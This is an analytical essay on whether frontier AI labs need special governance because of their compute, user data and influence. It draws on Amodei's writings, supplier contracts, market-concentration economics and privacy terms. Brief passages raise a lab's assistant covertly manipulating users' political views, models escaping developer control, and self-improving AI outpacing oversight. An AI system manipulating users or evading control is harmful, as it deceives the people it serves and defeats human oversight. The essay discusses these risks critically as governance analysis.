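# Should AI Labs Be Governed as Power Brokers Because of Their Datacenters and User Data?

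## What does it mean to call AI labs power brokers?

A power broker is a private body that controls something others need and so has influence over people or governments beyond its own market. Some critics of the AI industry apply this idea to the companies that build the most capable AI models, and the chief executive of one of those companies does too, though in different words. They argue that such companies need checks beyond those in ordinary company law.

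AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop models at or near the limit of current capability. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) counted five to ten of them in the United States and put the cost of a leading system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

Much of that money goes on compute, meaning the chips and datacenter capacity used to train AI models and then run them to answer users' requests. The same hardware can largely do both, so a lab that has just finished training a model also has the means to run a great many copies of it. Labs also accumulate user data, which consists of whatever people and organisations type, upload or reveal when they use a model, and the records of that use. Some of this data is very sensitive, because people consult chatbots about their illnesses and their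 employers' plans.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company. Their directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of the people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation.

### Amodei's case against his own industry

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI lab Anthropic, published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay about the risks of what he calls powerful AI. He means systems that outdo a Nobel laureate in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at once. He asks the reader to imagine fifty million such systems appearing in a datacenter around 2027 and to consider who might use them to seize power.

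Amodei lists four candidates in order of severity. The first is the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with strong AI industries, undemocratic countries that host large datacenters, and AI companies. He conceded that including AI companies was "somewhat awkward" for him. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted the passage at length. The companies control large datacenters, train the models and know best how to use them. Some also have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people.

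In his account, the labs lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Much of what a lab would have to build to dominate a population would be illegal, or at least look very suspicious. But he thought a lab could still use its own products to "brainwash" its customers. He added that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is unlikely to be enough for companies with this much capability. He wanted the public to watch the labs and their ties to government closely, and suggested that labs publicly promise not to take certain actions.

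Amodei's ranking is a little odd, because the countries in third place mostly do not build leading models, and foreign companies often built their datacenters, while the lower-ranked labs have datacenters, models and expertise. Presumably the countries rank higher because they already have police and armies, and could seize the datacenters on their soil. If so, Amodei's ranking treats compute as dangerous mainly when it is combined with a way to coerce or persuade people, which for a lab is its access to users.

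In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that companies have at times become so powerful that they "capture the state or adopt quasi-state characteristics", citing the Gilded Age in the United States and the East India Company in Britain. He concluded that neither governments nor companies can safely have sole charge of AI, and that companies therefore need more internal separation of power than is usual. One example he gave was Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission.

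One of his two precedents, the East India Company, was a chartered trading firm that kept its own armies and governed much of India, and no lab has comparable powers. The other, the Gilded Age, when American railway and oil magnates turned fortunes into political influence, is the closer match. In January Amodei had noted that John D. Rockefeller's wealth came to about 2% of US output, and that Elon Musk's had passed the equivalent figure before AI had made most of its economic impact. He also worried that datacenters, by supplying a substantial share of American growth, were tying the government's interests to those of the technology companies.

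"Power broker" is shorthand for all this, and Amodei does not use the term. He also puts little emphasis on the labs' possession of user data. He is concerned that an assistant that talks to someone every day for years could shape what that person thinks. Data matters here because an assistant that knows its user well can presumably persuade better. The June essay's discussion of stored data is about misuse by the state, which can buy information that Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk.

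### The argument in steps

Put together with what other critics say about data, the case runs as follows.

1. Labs control large amounts of compute, which is scarce.
2. Labs have unusual knowledge of their users and unusual access to them.
3. Compute, knowledge and access give labs power over other people.
4. Existing checks do not adequately constrain that power.
5. Labs therefore need special governance, beyond what applies to ordinary companies.

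The first premise is the easiest to support. Caputo (2025) points out that regulators can tell which companies are training ever larger models by tracking the resources they consume, which would be impractical if thousands of firms had those resources. Still, "control" covers both owning a datacenter and renting space in one, and a lab that rents depends on the datacenter's owner.

The second premise claims both that labs reach many people and that they hold sensitive user data, and each claim needs its own evidence. A lab might reach a hundred million people and keep almost no data about them, or it might hold the confidential files of a few thousand businesses and have no public audience.

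Most of the difficulty is in the third. A large datacenter gives its owner power over other people only if they are unable to take their business elsewhere, to notice that someone is steering them, or to resist.

Amodei mostly asserts the fourth premise rather than demonstrating it. He also concedes that much of what a lab would need to do is illegal, which means the law already covers that part, at least on paper. He would probably reply by pointing to speed and secrecy. In June he warned that AI could suddenly give someone great power while "routing around existing mechanisms of democratic oversight". That prediction concerns more capable systems than the ones he was describing, and readers who doubt it have less reason to accept the premise.

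Even if the first four assumptions hold, the conclusion also assumes that special governance would be better than leaving the gap unfilled. Rules can entrench the companies they bind, and a government that tightly controls the labs also concentrates power.

### Three kinds of power

People who say AI labs are too powerful may have quite different problems in mind, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

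Market power is the ability to raise prices, worsen terms or exclude rivals without losing the business that competition would normally take away. Governments usually respond with competition law. Where competition cannot work, they turn to utility regulation, which requires the provider of an essential service to serve everyone on fair terms. Whether a lab has market power depends on whether its customers can leave and whether new rivals can get started.

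Power over users is the ability to affect what people believe or do, or to exploit what they have confided. A lab can have this power without a monopoly. If ten labs each had a hundred million customers, competition might keep them from raising prices, but each could still tilt its assistant's answers about an election. Competition would help if users noticed and left, but they are unlikely to notice covert influence. The remedies therefore address labs' conduct through duties of loyalty to users, limits on the use of their data, and outside inspection of how the models behave.

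State-like power is the ability to do what normally only governments do, or to make a government do what one wants. The best example in Amodei's own writing is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. He says that it upset cybersecurity around the world and proved that AI models are now strategically important tools. If that is right, a company deciding who may use such a model is making the kind of decision a defence ministry usually makes. This power has little to do with the company's market share or how many people chat with its assistant, and breaking up the company might leave several companies with the same capability. The fitting remedies resemble constitutional checks: divided authority inside the firm, outside bodies with the legal power to say no, and limits on what the firm and the government may do for each other.

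One kind of power can grow into another, as the Gilded Age fortunes did. An extreme version of this surfaced in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. According to Fortune, Baker took this to mean that Anthropic and the US government alone would decide who got access to the technology. Amodei responded with a long post on X defending his company's approach to regulation and risk. The remark is hearsay from an unfriendly source and is poor evidence of anyone's intentions. But a company in that position would hold all three kinds of power at once, and there would be very little competition left for the law to protect.

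### Dangerous products and powerful owners

Most of Amodei's concrete proposals treat AI as a dangerous product. He compares models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants independent testers to examine the most capable ones before release. A product regulator asks whether a model could kill people if it fails or someone misuses it, while someone worried about a powerful owner would ask who directs the company, what it may do with its own machines, and who can overrule it.

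A lab can have political power without its models having dangerous capabilities, or vice versa. A model could pass every safety test on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and its owner could still use it very effectively to sway voters towards a preferred candidate. A startup with no political power might also release something lethal.

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply to the company, which sounds like regulating the owner. They think AI developers resemble banks. The law can approve drugs one at a time because a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous through something its maker does later. It supervises the bank itself because a failure in a bank's procedures can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. As an illustration, they suggest that the rules apply to any developer spending over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research.

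Ball and Ramakrishnan also have a practical reason for regulating labs rather than models. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models according to the compute used in training. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding and that the bill almost certainly would not have covered. Rules about models also miss risks that lie outside the models themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples include a thief stealing a valuable algorithm, a lab quietly abolishing its internal safeguards, and a lab keeping a model to itself to make money on the financial markets.

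The last two come close to the power-broker worry. But Ball and Ramakrishnan focus on the company because its procedures can make its systems dangerous. A careful lab that never lost a secret or had an accident would satisfy them, even if it had far too much influence.

Anthropic's own framework of June 2026 uses a developer's size to help decide who is covered, but the duties it imposes are mainly about dangerous models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it would cover developers that train models with more than a certain amount of compute and also have either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending. Amodei would let the government block a release only for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could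 not use this power against a lab for slanting its chatbot in its own political favour.

Rules can also bind firms without reducing their power. A proposal in Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation for AI whose rules would have the force of law for every frontier developer, subject to appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. To address the fear that industry would capture the organisation, the proposal calls for careful design of its governance. If that design failed to prevent capture, the industry would be writing law for itself.

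### A lab chief's interest in the question

Criticism of the January essay began on the day it came out. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, praised much of it but warned that Amodei has "significant skin in the game", since Anthropic's valuation was rising fast. Frazier also argued that expensive compliance and vague safety standards favour incumbents, and so can worsen the concentration of power that Amodei fears. Recent state laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue, but Frazier notes that startups dispute whether this spares them the burden.

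A day later, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) called the essay as much a "novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy. Kahn did not think Amodei was insincere, but he observed that Amodei's remedies matched Anthropic's brand and that Amodei kept citing the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for Claude, which sets Anthropic apart from its competitors. One could add that a warning about mass brainwashing is most damaging to the labs with the largest consumer audiences, while Anthropic has done especially well with businesses.

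None of this makes the argument wrong, since someone with a commercial interest in an issue can still be right about it. A chief executive who announces that companies like his need outside control is also inviting some burdens on his own company, even if he is telling investors that it may soon matter as much as a state. Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing in the same month as the June essay.

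The more telling complaint is that Amodei's proposals address a different problem from the one he described. In November 2025, he told *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the big decisions about AI (Rogelberg, 2026), which is a worry about who holds power. A year later, he published an essay setting out five principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". But the reason he gave was about safety, that a single reckless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved. Rules that fully met that concern might leave the careful companies as powerful as before.

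Other critics focus on who writes the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks regulation is necessary but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to a September essay in which Amodei proposed slowing AI development. He agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. In October Merchant, in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, attacked a bill that Anthropic was reportedly offering to members of Congress. According to the Politico report he quotes, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Merchant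 calls this "a bad joke" as a safety measure. The blocking power also would not apply to a lab that manipulated its own users, the one thing Amodei singled out in January as something a lab could do.

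## How much power do datacenters give the labs?

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies that own the datacenters. Their control over compute therefore depends mostly on rental contracts, which give the labs less power if the cloud companies can easily end them.

### Owners and tenants

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, which Epoch AI attributes to TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself.

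The ranking looks different when it is based on who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates five labs' chip use in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of a few years ago.

| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Who owns the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies |
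| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud companies, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly SpaceX |

The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how much of the parent company's hardware goes to the lab. A lab with a million H100s could carry out dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

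These quantities are enormous, but not most of the world's compute. Epoch AI's best guess in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) was that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025, and that all five labs used less than half. Much of the rest goes to selecting advertisements and posts for social media feeds, or to running models from smaller developers.

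The share is probably rising. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two labs start with 20% of world compute and grow a third faster than the total, which doubles their share in two and a half years and brings it to about 80% within five. Real growth could fall well short of this, because the whole industry already spends close to $1 trillion a year on chips and datacenters, and someone has to keep financing it. Even so, both labs are spending heavily. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

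### What the labs have promised to pay

Anthropic's contracts became public in October 2026 with the prospectus for its stock market listing. The first version left the total blank, so readers added up the pieces and got quite different answers. Forlini (2026) arrived at the figure in the title of *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, arrived at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic then reported totals of $895.4 billion on November 2 and $900.9 billion on November 10, nearly all of it for compute and related infrastructure.

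Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and about half by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). At that rate, the next year's payments would slightly exceed the company's revenue. But it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it is not about to run out of money.

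The total mixes firm promises with much looser ones. The figures below for the largest agreements with named suppliers come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
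| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027, and SpaceX can do the same |

Anthropic owes the three minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. Much of the rest is leases on chips and buildings. At the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, while it had spent $482 million on property and equipment over the previous six months, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Even "Anthropic Direct", the company's plan for its own datacenters, relies on partners to find the land and power, run the buildings and lease the compute to Anthropic.

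The figure for OpenAI is much less reliable. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post from September, put OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion and Anthropic's at $517 billion. Anthropic's own total two months later was far higher, partly because it kept signing contracts, so the OpenAI figure could easily be out of date too. OpenAI's suppliers include Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and, since February 2026, Amazon.

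### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, own shares in it and buy its models. People often call this circular financing, because a supplier's investment in a lab can come back as revenue.

In its April 2026 agreement, for example, Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and offered up to $15 billion more in instalments of $5 billion. Zinner explains that each instalment becomes available when Anthropic reaches a compute capacity milestone under its commercial agreements with Amazon. Anthropic can then use the money to pay its bills from Amazon. Amazon gets both sales and shares in a customer whose value depends partly on having that capacity. Google has a similar arrangement, under which it bought $10 billion of shares and offered up to $20 billion more.

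The two companies' investments total $50 billion, a little over a fifth of the minimum that Anthropic owes them. The funding is partly circular, but most of the money still has to come from customers and other investors.

Other companies carry some of the risk as well. Epoch AI traced roughly $35 billion of debt that paid for TPU systems for Anthropic to lease. Broadcom, a chip company, has conditionally agreed to support much of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. If Anthropic failed, its suppliers would lose a customer and an investment, and some would have debts to cover, so they have strong reasons to keep it going. This gives a lab some protection that an ordinary tenant lacks.

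The investments have given the suppliers little formal say. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Amazon's stake is capped at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each can waive its own cap. The suppliers' leverage comes mostly from the compute contracts.

### How compute becomes power

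Datacenters most obviously give labs power through training. A company that cannot afford a leading training run cannot build a leading model, however good its ideas are. Competing also costs more than the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* points out that labs first spend heavily on experiments at various scales. A newcomer has to pay for failed experiments too, unless it can copy somebody else's results.

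Scarcity also gives large buyers power over smaller ones. The price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. A university or startup with no ties to either lab would have paid more as a result.

A lab that is short of capacity must also choose among its customers. Suppose a law firm and a software startup both build their products on the same model, and the startup competes with one of the lab's products. The lab could give the startup slower service or lower limits, and the startup might never learn whether this was technically necessary. Normally the startup could go to another lab. Amodei has said that a shortage could send Anthropic's customers to competitors. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of the company's contracts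 let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The threat to the startup is serious only if all the good labs are short of capacity at once. That is quite possible, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

A lab can also use a finished model internally before releasing it, while nobody outside can buy the same service. The lab might use it to write code for the next model, look for weaknesses in other people's software or, in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, trade on the financial markets.

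Anthropic's accounts show that it has plenty of computing capacity for internal use, but not how much of that capacity unreleased models take up. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Most of the rest went on research and development, which includes training and experiments as well as any internal work by unreleased models.

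### Why the market might shrink to a few labs

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives the standard economic account of why AI could end up with very few suppliers. Training a general model costs a lab a large sum once, however many people use the result. Adapting the model to a particular industry costs much less, and answering one more request costs very little. The average cost per user therefore falls as the number of users rises, which economists call economies of scale. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can do different tasks, such as checking code and planning holidays.

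An invented example shows how strong this can be. Two labs each spend $10 billion on a training run and $60 a year to serve each user, and the full cost of the run is counted against a single year.

- With a billion users, the run costs $10 per user, and the total is $70.
- With 50 million users, the run costs $200 per user, and the total is $260.

The bigger lab can charge $100 per user and make a $30 billion profit. Its smaller rival would lose $160 per user at that price. If experiments triple each lab's fixed cost to $30 billion, the total cost per user rises to $90 for the bigger lab and $660 for the smaller one, which would then lose $560 per user at the same price.

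But the small lab does not have to buy the most expensive training run. If it waits until it can make a slightly older kind of model for $1 billion, its cost per user falls to $80 with 50 million users. It can then survive if enough customers accept the older model. Being small is therefore a much less severe disadvantage for a lab that follows slightly behind the leader than for one that tries to match it.

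Korinek and Vipra call the danger market tipping. They compare AI with online platforms, where many companies entered, most lost money for years, and one or a few survivors then earned monopoly profits. The comparison partly fits. As training gets more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer labs, and users stay with a product out of habit. But a ChatGPT user, unlike a social network user, gains little directly when a friend joins. Data from users helps labs improve their models, though Korinek and Vipra did not think it was the main source of progress. The market is also growing, which makes room for more companies.

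Competition was fierce when they wrote in September 2024. In blind comparisons by users, the top model would have beaten the fifth-ranked one only 57% of the time, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. They saw little cause for concern if this continued. They cited Elon Musk's xAI as evidence that newcomers could still enter the market, since it had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

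By May 2026, xAI was part of SpaceX and had agreed to rent its entire first large datacenter to Anthropic. It was still competing, since it was training its own models and expanding a second datacenter. But even with plenty of money and hardware, xAI evidently thought much of its compute was worth more to a competitor than to itself.

Korinek and Vipra also worried about vertical integration, in which one company operates at several stages of production, and specifically about labs combining with companies that already have significant market power. A cloud company with its own lab could keep scarce chips for that lab or charge rival labs more for them. It could also steer its existing customers towards its own model. Companies can combine without a formal takeover. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller lab, alongside a $650 million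 licensing deal.

Google goes furthest in this direction. It designs chips, owns more compute than anyone else, runs a leading lab, and can offer its models through its own search engine and email service. It also supplies Anthropic and owns part of it.

### Who holds the power?

Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. In its prospectus, which Forlini quotes, Anthropic warns that these companies might "prioritize their own compute needs". They might also learn about Anthropic's plans from the capacity it orders.

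SpaceX could do more damage. Anthropic expects it to deliver all the agreed capacity in December 2026, and will then be paying it about $3.1 billion a month. That is close to Anthropic's average monthly spending on all compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. From early 2027 SpaceX can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) notes that this right begins before the capacity meant to replace SpaceX's arrives. SpaceX would lose a great deal of income, which is a good reason to expect it not to end them, but Musk runs a competing lab and may not always put that income first.

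The other cloud companies are less free to cut off a lab. By Sean's calculation, Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon make up about 19% of the revenue that Amazon's cloud division has under contract, so Amazon could hardly cut Anthropic off without hurting itself. Anthropic has also spent years on software that moves its work between Google's, Amazon's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so that no single supplier can easily force terms on it.

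The labs depend on Nvidia to different degrees. Korinek and Vipra cited an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for datacenter graphics chips, the kind that most labs use for AI. That figure excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which do the same job. Anthropic relies heavily on both, and DeepMind can mostly use TPUs. OpenAI has probably depended more on Nvidia, since Epoch AI estimates its compute from the specifications of Nvidia's chips.

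The two independent labs therefore share the power that datacenters give them with their suppliers. A supplier could in principle switch off the machines to stop a lab from doing something dangerous, but it would have to know what the lab was doing and be willing to give up billions of dollars. This is a weak check, and DeepMind doesn't face even that, because Google owns both the lab and its datacenters. Amodei's warning about AI companies that control large datacenters applies more literally to Google than to Anthropic.

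### How far behind is everyone else?

If outsiders can soon get a model nearly as good as the best, owning a training cluster gives a lab less power than the cluster's price suggests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the best test of whether outsiders can.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses benchmark scores to compare open-weight models with the best closed models available to the public. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. In June, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at four months, slightly more than in October 2025. The gap also depends on the task. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, where a lead is especially useful to a government or a criminal.

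Three months is a short lead to get from spending billions of dollars. In the invented example above, a company that downloads an open-weight model pays to run it but not to train it. A lab that charged several hundred dollars for a service that costs $60 to run would soon lose many of its customers.

But these estimates compare publicly available models. If a lab keeps a better model for itself, outsiders are more than three months behind what it actually has. Anyone who downloads a model also needs chips to run it. A small company can match the quality of the leading lab's work in a few months and still lack the chips to do a thousandth as much of it. Cloud companies can rent out chips whichever model people choose, so open-weight models weaken them less than they weaken the labs, which gives Amazon a good reason to release Ergo for free.

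There is a more general argument that the labs' advantage will fade. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from the finding that a model's error in predicting text falls ever more slowly as training compute grows. A common formula for this is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the error, C is the training compute, E is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are positive constants. A lab with more compute can only get closer to E. So its lead over a poorer rival can never be larger than the rival's own remaining distance from E, and that distance shrinks as the rival's compute grows.

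Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the avoidable error, the part above E. If a small developer has an avoidable error of 1, a lab with a hundred times more compute has 0.49, a gap of 0.51. If both then get a thousand times more compute, their errors fall to about 0.34 and 0.17, and the gap falls to 0.17. The larger lab still has a hundred times as much compute, but its lead has shrunk by about two thirds.

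The argument's weakest point is the step from prediction error to power. Gundlach and colleagues argue that differences in this error track differences in ability, but a small reduction might decide whether a model finishes a week-long task or gets stuck on the fourth day. Their model also assumes that every developer gets the same error from the same amount of compute, whereas a lab with a better, secret training method would get a lower one. The gap could also take a long time to close, since the poorer developers need much more compute first. The argument gives a good reason to doubt that one lab will stay ahead for decades just by buying more chips, but it is less reassuring about the next few years.

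### If AI speeds up AI research

A three-month lead may matter far more if AI does much of the work of building the next AI. Korinek and Vipra described this as an intelligence feedback loop, in which the lab with the best internal model makes faster progress on the next model, which then speeds up work on the one after that. At the extreme, a lab whose model can improve itself without human help keeps getting further ahead of its competitors.

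Suppose AI makes research ten times as fast. A lab could then make as much progress in three months as it used to make in two and a half years. A rival that speeds up in the same way three months later stays three months behind, but the gap between the two labs' models becomes as large as the gap between the models of mid-2024 and those of December 2026. The leading lab could do things that no one else could match or perhaps even detect, and three months might be long enough to do them.

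Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors in its November filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger extra safety rules. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus makes this kind of self-improvement the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. A company selling shares has an interest in telling such a story, but Anthropic listed the warning among the risks to investors and would have to follow the extra rules.

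Korinek and Vipra add the condition that further progress must not get harder too quickly. If each improvement takes ten times as much research as the last, a tenfold speedup only maintains the old pace. A shortage of chips could also slow progress. An AI researcher that proposes a hundred promising experiments in an afternoon still needs hardware to run them on, and the leading lab may not have enough. Such a shortage would make compute even more valuable and return some power to its owners. Anthropic, for example, might have the best AI researchers in the world and still depend on Google, Amazon and SpaceX for the hardware to run them.

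## What do labs learn from their users, and who else can get at it?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, but they collect user data themselves. A model has to read a question to answer it, so whatever a customer types into ChatGPT or Claude reaches the lab in readable form. The law, the lab's published terms and the customer's settings determine what happens to it next.

### What the terms allow

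Most of the consumer terms below come from OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023), which Meta has since updated. "De-identified" means the company has removed the details that tie a chat to a person's account.

| Company | Does it train on consumers' chats? | How long does it keep them? | Does it use them for advertising? |
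|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Yes, for users of the free and low-cost Go plans |
| Anthropic | Only if the user allows it | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | No; in February 2026 it promised to keep Claude free of ads |
| Google | Yes, unless the user turns off a setting called Keep Activity | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read | No |
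| Meta | Yes | It may retain what users share in chats | Yes, since December 2025 |

Anthropic's policy on training with consumer chats has moved closer to its rivals' policies. Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit* describes an older policy, under which the company trained on a consumer's chats only if that person had opted in or sent feedback. Anthropic (2025) later told existing users that after October 8 they would have to choose a training setting to keep using Claude.

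OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and PPC Land (2026) reports an internal target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for the year. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) explains how the ads work. If users agree to personalised ads, the ads are based on their past chats. Users who refuse still see generic ads, based partly on the current chat, unless they pay for a better plan or accept a free one with tighter limits. Advertisers receive only total views and clicks, but they may tell OpenAI what a person has bought from them.

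Meta uses people's AI chats to choose which ads they see, so someone who chats about hiking might then see ads for boots (Meta, 2025). It doesn't use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other topics this way, but its software has to identify those conversations in order to exclude them. Google promises to tell users clearly if it ever starts using Gemini chats for ads, but doesn't promise never to do so.

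A company can also rewrite its terms. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker, had captured 20 versions of OpenAI's US policy by October 2026.

Businesses get better terms than consumers. OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and Anthropic has the same default. But Vaughan (2026), in *The 42-State Attorneys General Investigation into OpenAI*, warns programmers that OpenAI stores for 30 days what their software sends to its models, unless they negotiate an exemption. Google said in 2025 that it neither trained on its business customers' Gemini chats nor had people review them. Meta offers businesses an AI that answers their customers' messages. According to Meta (2025), it can see those chats, such as a shopper's question about a refund, and may use them to improve its AI.

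### One conversation, from typing to deletion

Suppose a nurse in Ohio with a free ChatGPT account has a tremor in her hand. She asks whether it could be Parkinson's disease, uploads a letter from her doctor, and asks how soon she would have to tell the hospital where she works.

OpenAI receives her questions and the letter, together with the time, details of her device, and an IP address that shows roughly where she is. It keeps the conversation in her account until she deletes it. If ChatGPT's memory feature has saved a note about the tremor, she has to delete that as well.

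OpenAI also monitors what people submit, looking for fraud and misuse. Her chat would presumably pass, but if OpenAI banned the content or her account for breaking its rules, it could keep the material even after she deleted it. Anthropic keeps a flagged chat for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. At Google, reviewers read a sample of chats to check the quality of the answers. Google disconnects those chats from the user's account, and deleting the originals doesn't remove the reviewed copies.

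OpenAI may also use the conversation for training unless she has opted out. She sees ads too because her account is free, although OpenAI says it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about its users.

When a user deletes a conversation, OpenAI has 30 days to remove it from its systems. It can keep the data longer for legal or security reasons, and the deadline does not apply to a copy it has already de-identified for training. Deletion also doesn't change a model that has already been trained on the text, as Anthropic explicitly says of its own models.

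If she had used a ChatGPT account provided by the hospital, OpenAI would not have trained on the chat by default, but the hospital's administrators could have read it.

### What is different from search and social media

Search engines and social networks have held sensitive records for decades, but a search company has to guess whether a search for "early signs of Parkinson's" came from a patient, a student or a worried son. The nurse told the chatbot who she was, what she feared and what she was thinking of hiding from her employer. People also give chatbots contracts, unreleased code and half-finished research, because the answers are better when the model has the whole document.

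Reading it all has also become cheap. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need about 133,000 hours, or 67 years of full-time work, to read a million conversations of 2,000 words each. If a small model can read a million words for 50 cents, it can read all those conversations for $1,000. Whoever holds the records could then use the model to answer the same question about every conversation, such as whether the writer is about to change jobs or apply for a patent.

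In June, Amodei worried about this kind of bulk analysis, though he was thinking of governments. OpenAI's terms already allow it to study de-identified conversations to see how people use its services and to conduct research. A lab could learn a great deal about an industry this way without looking up any individual.

### Courts, governments and leaks

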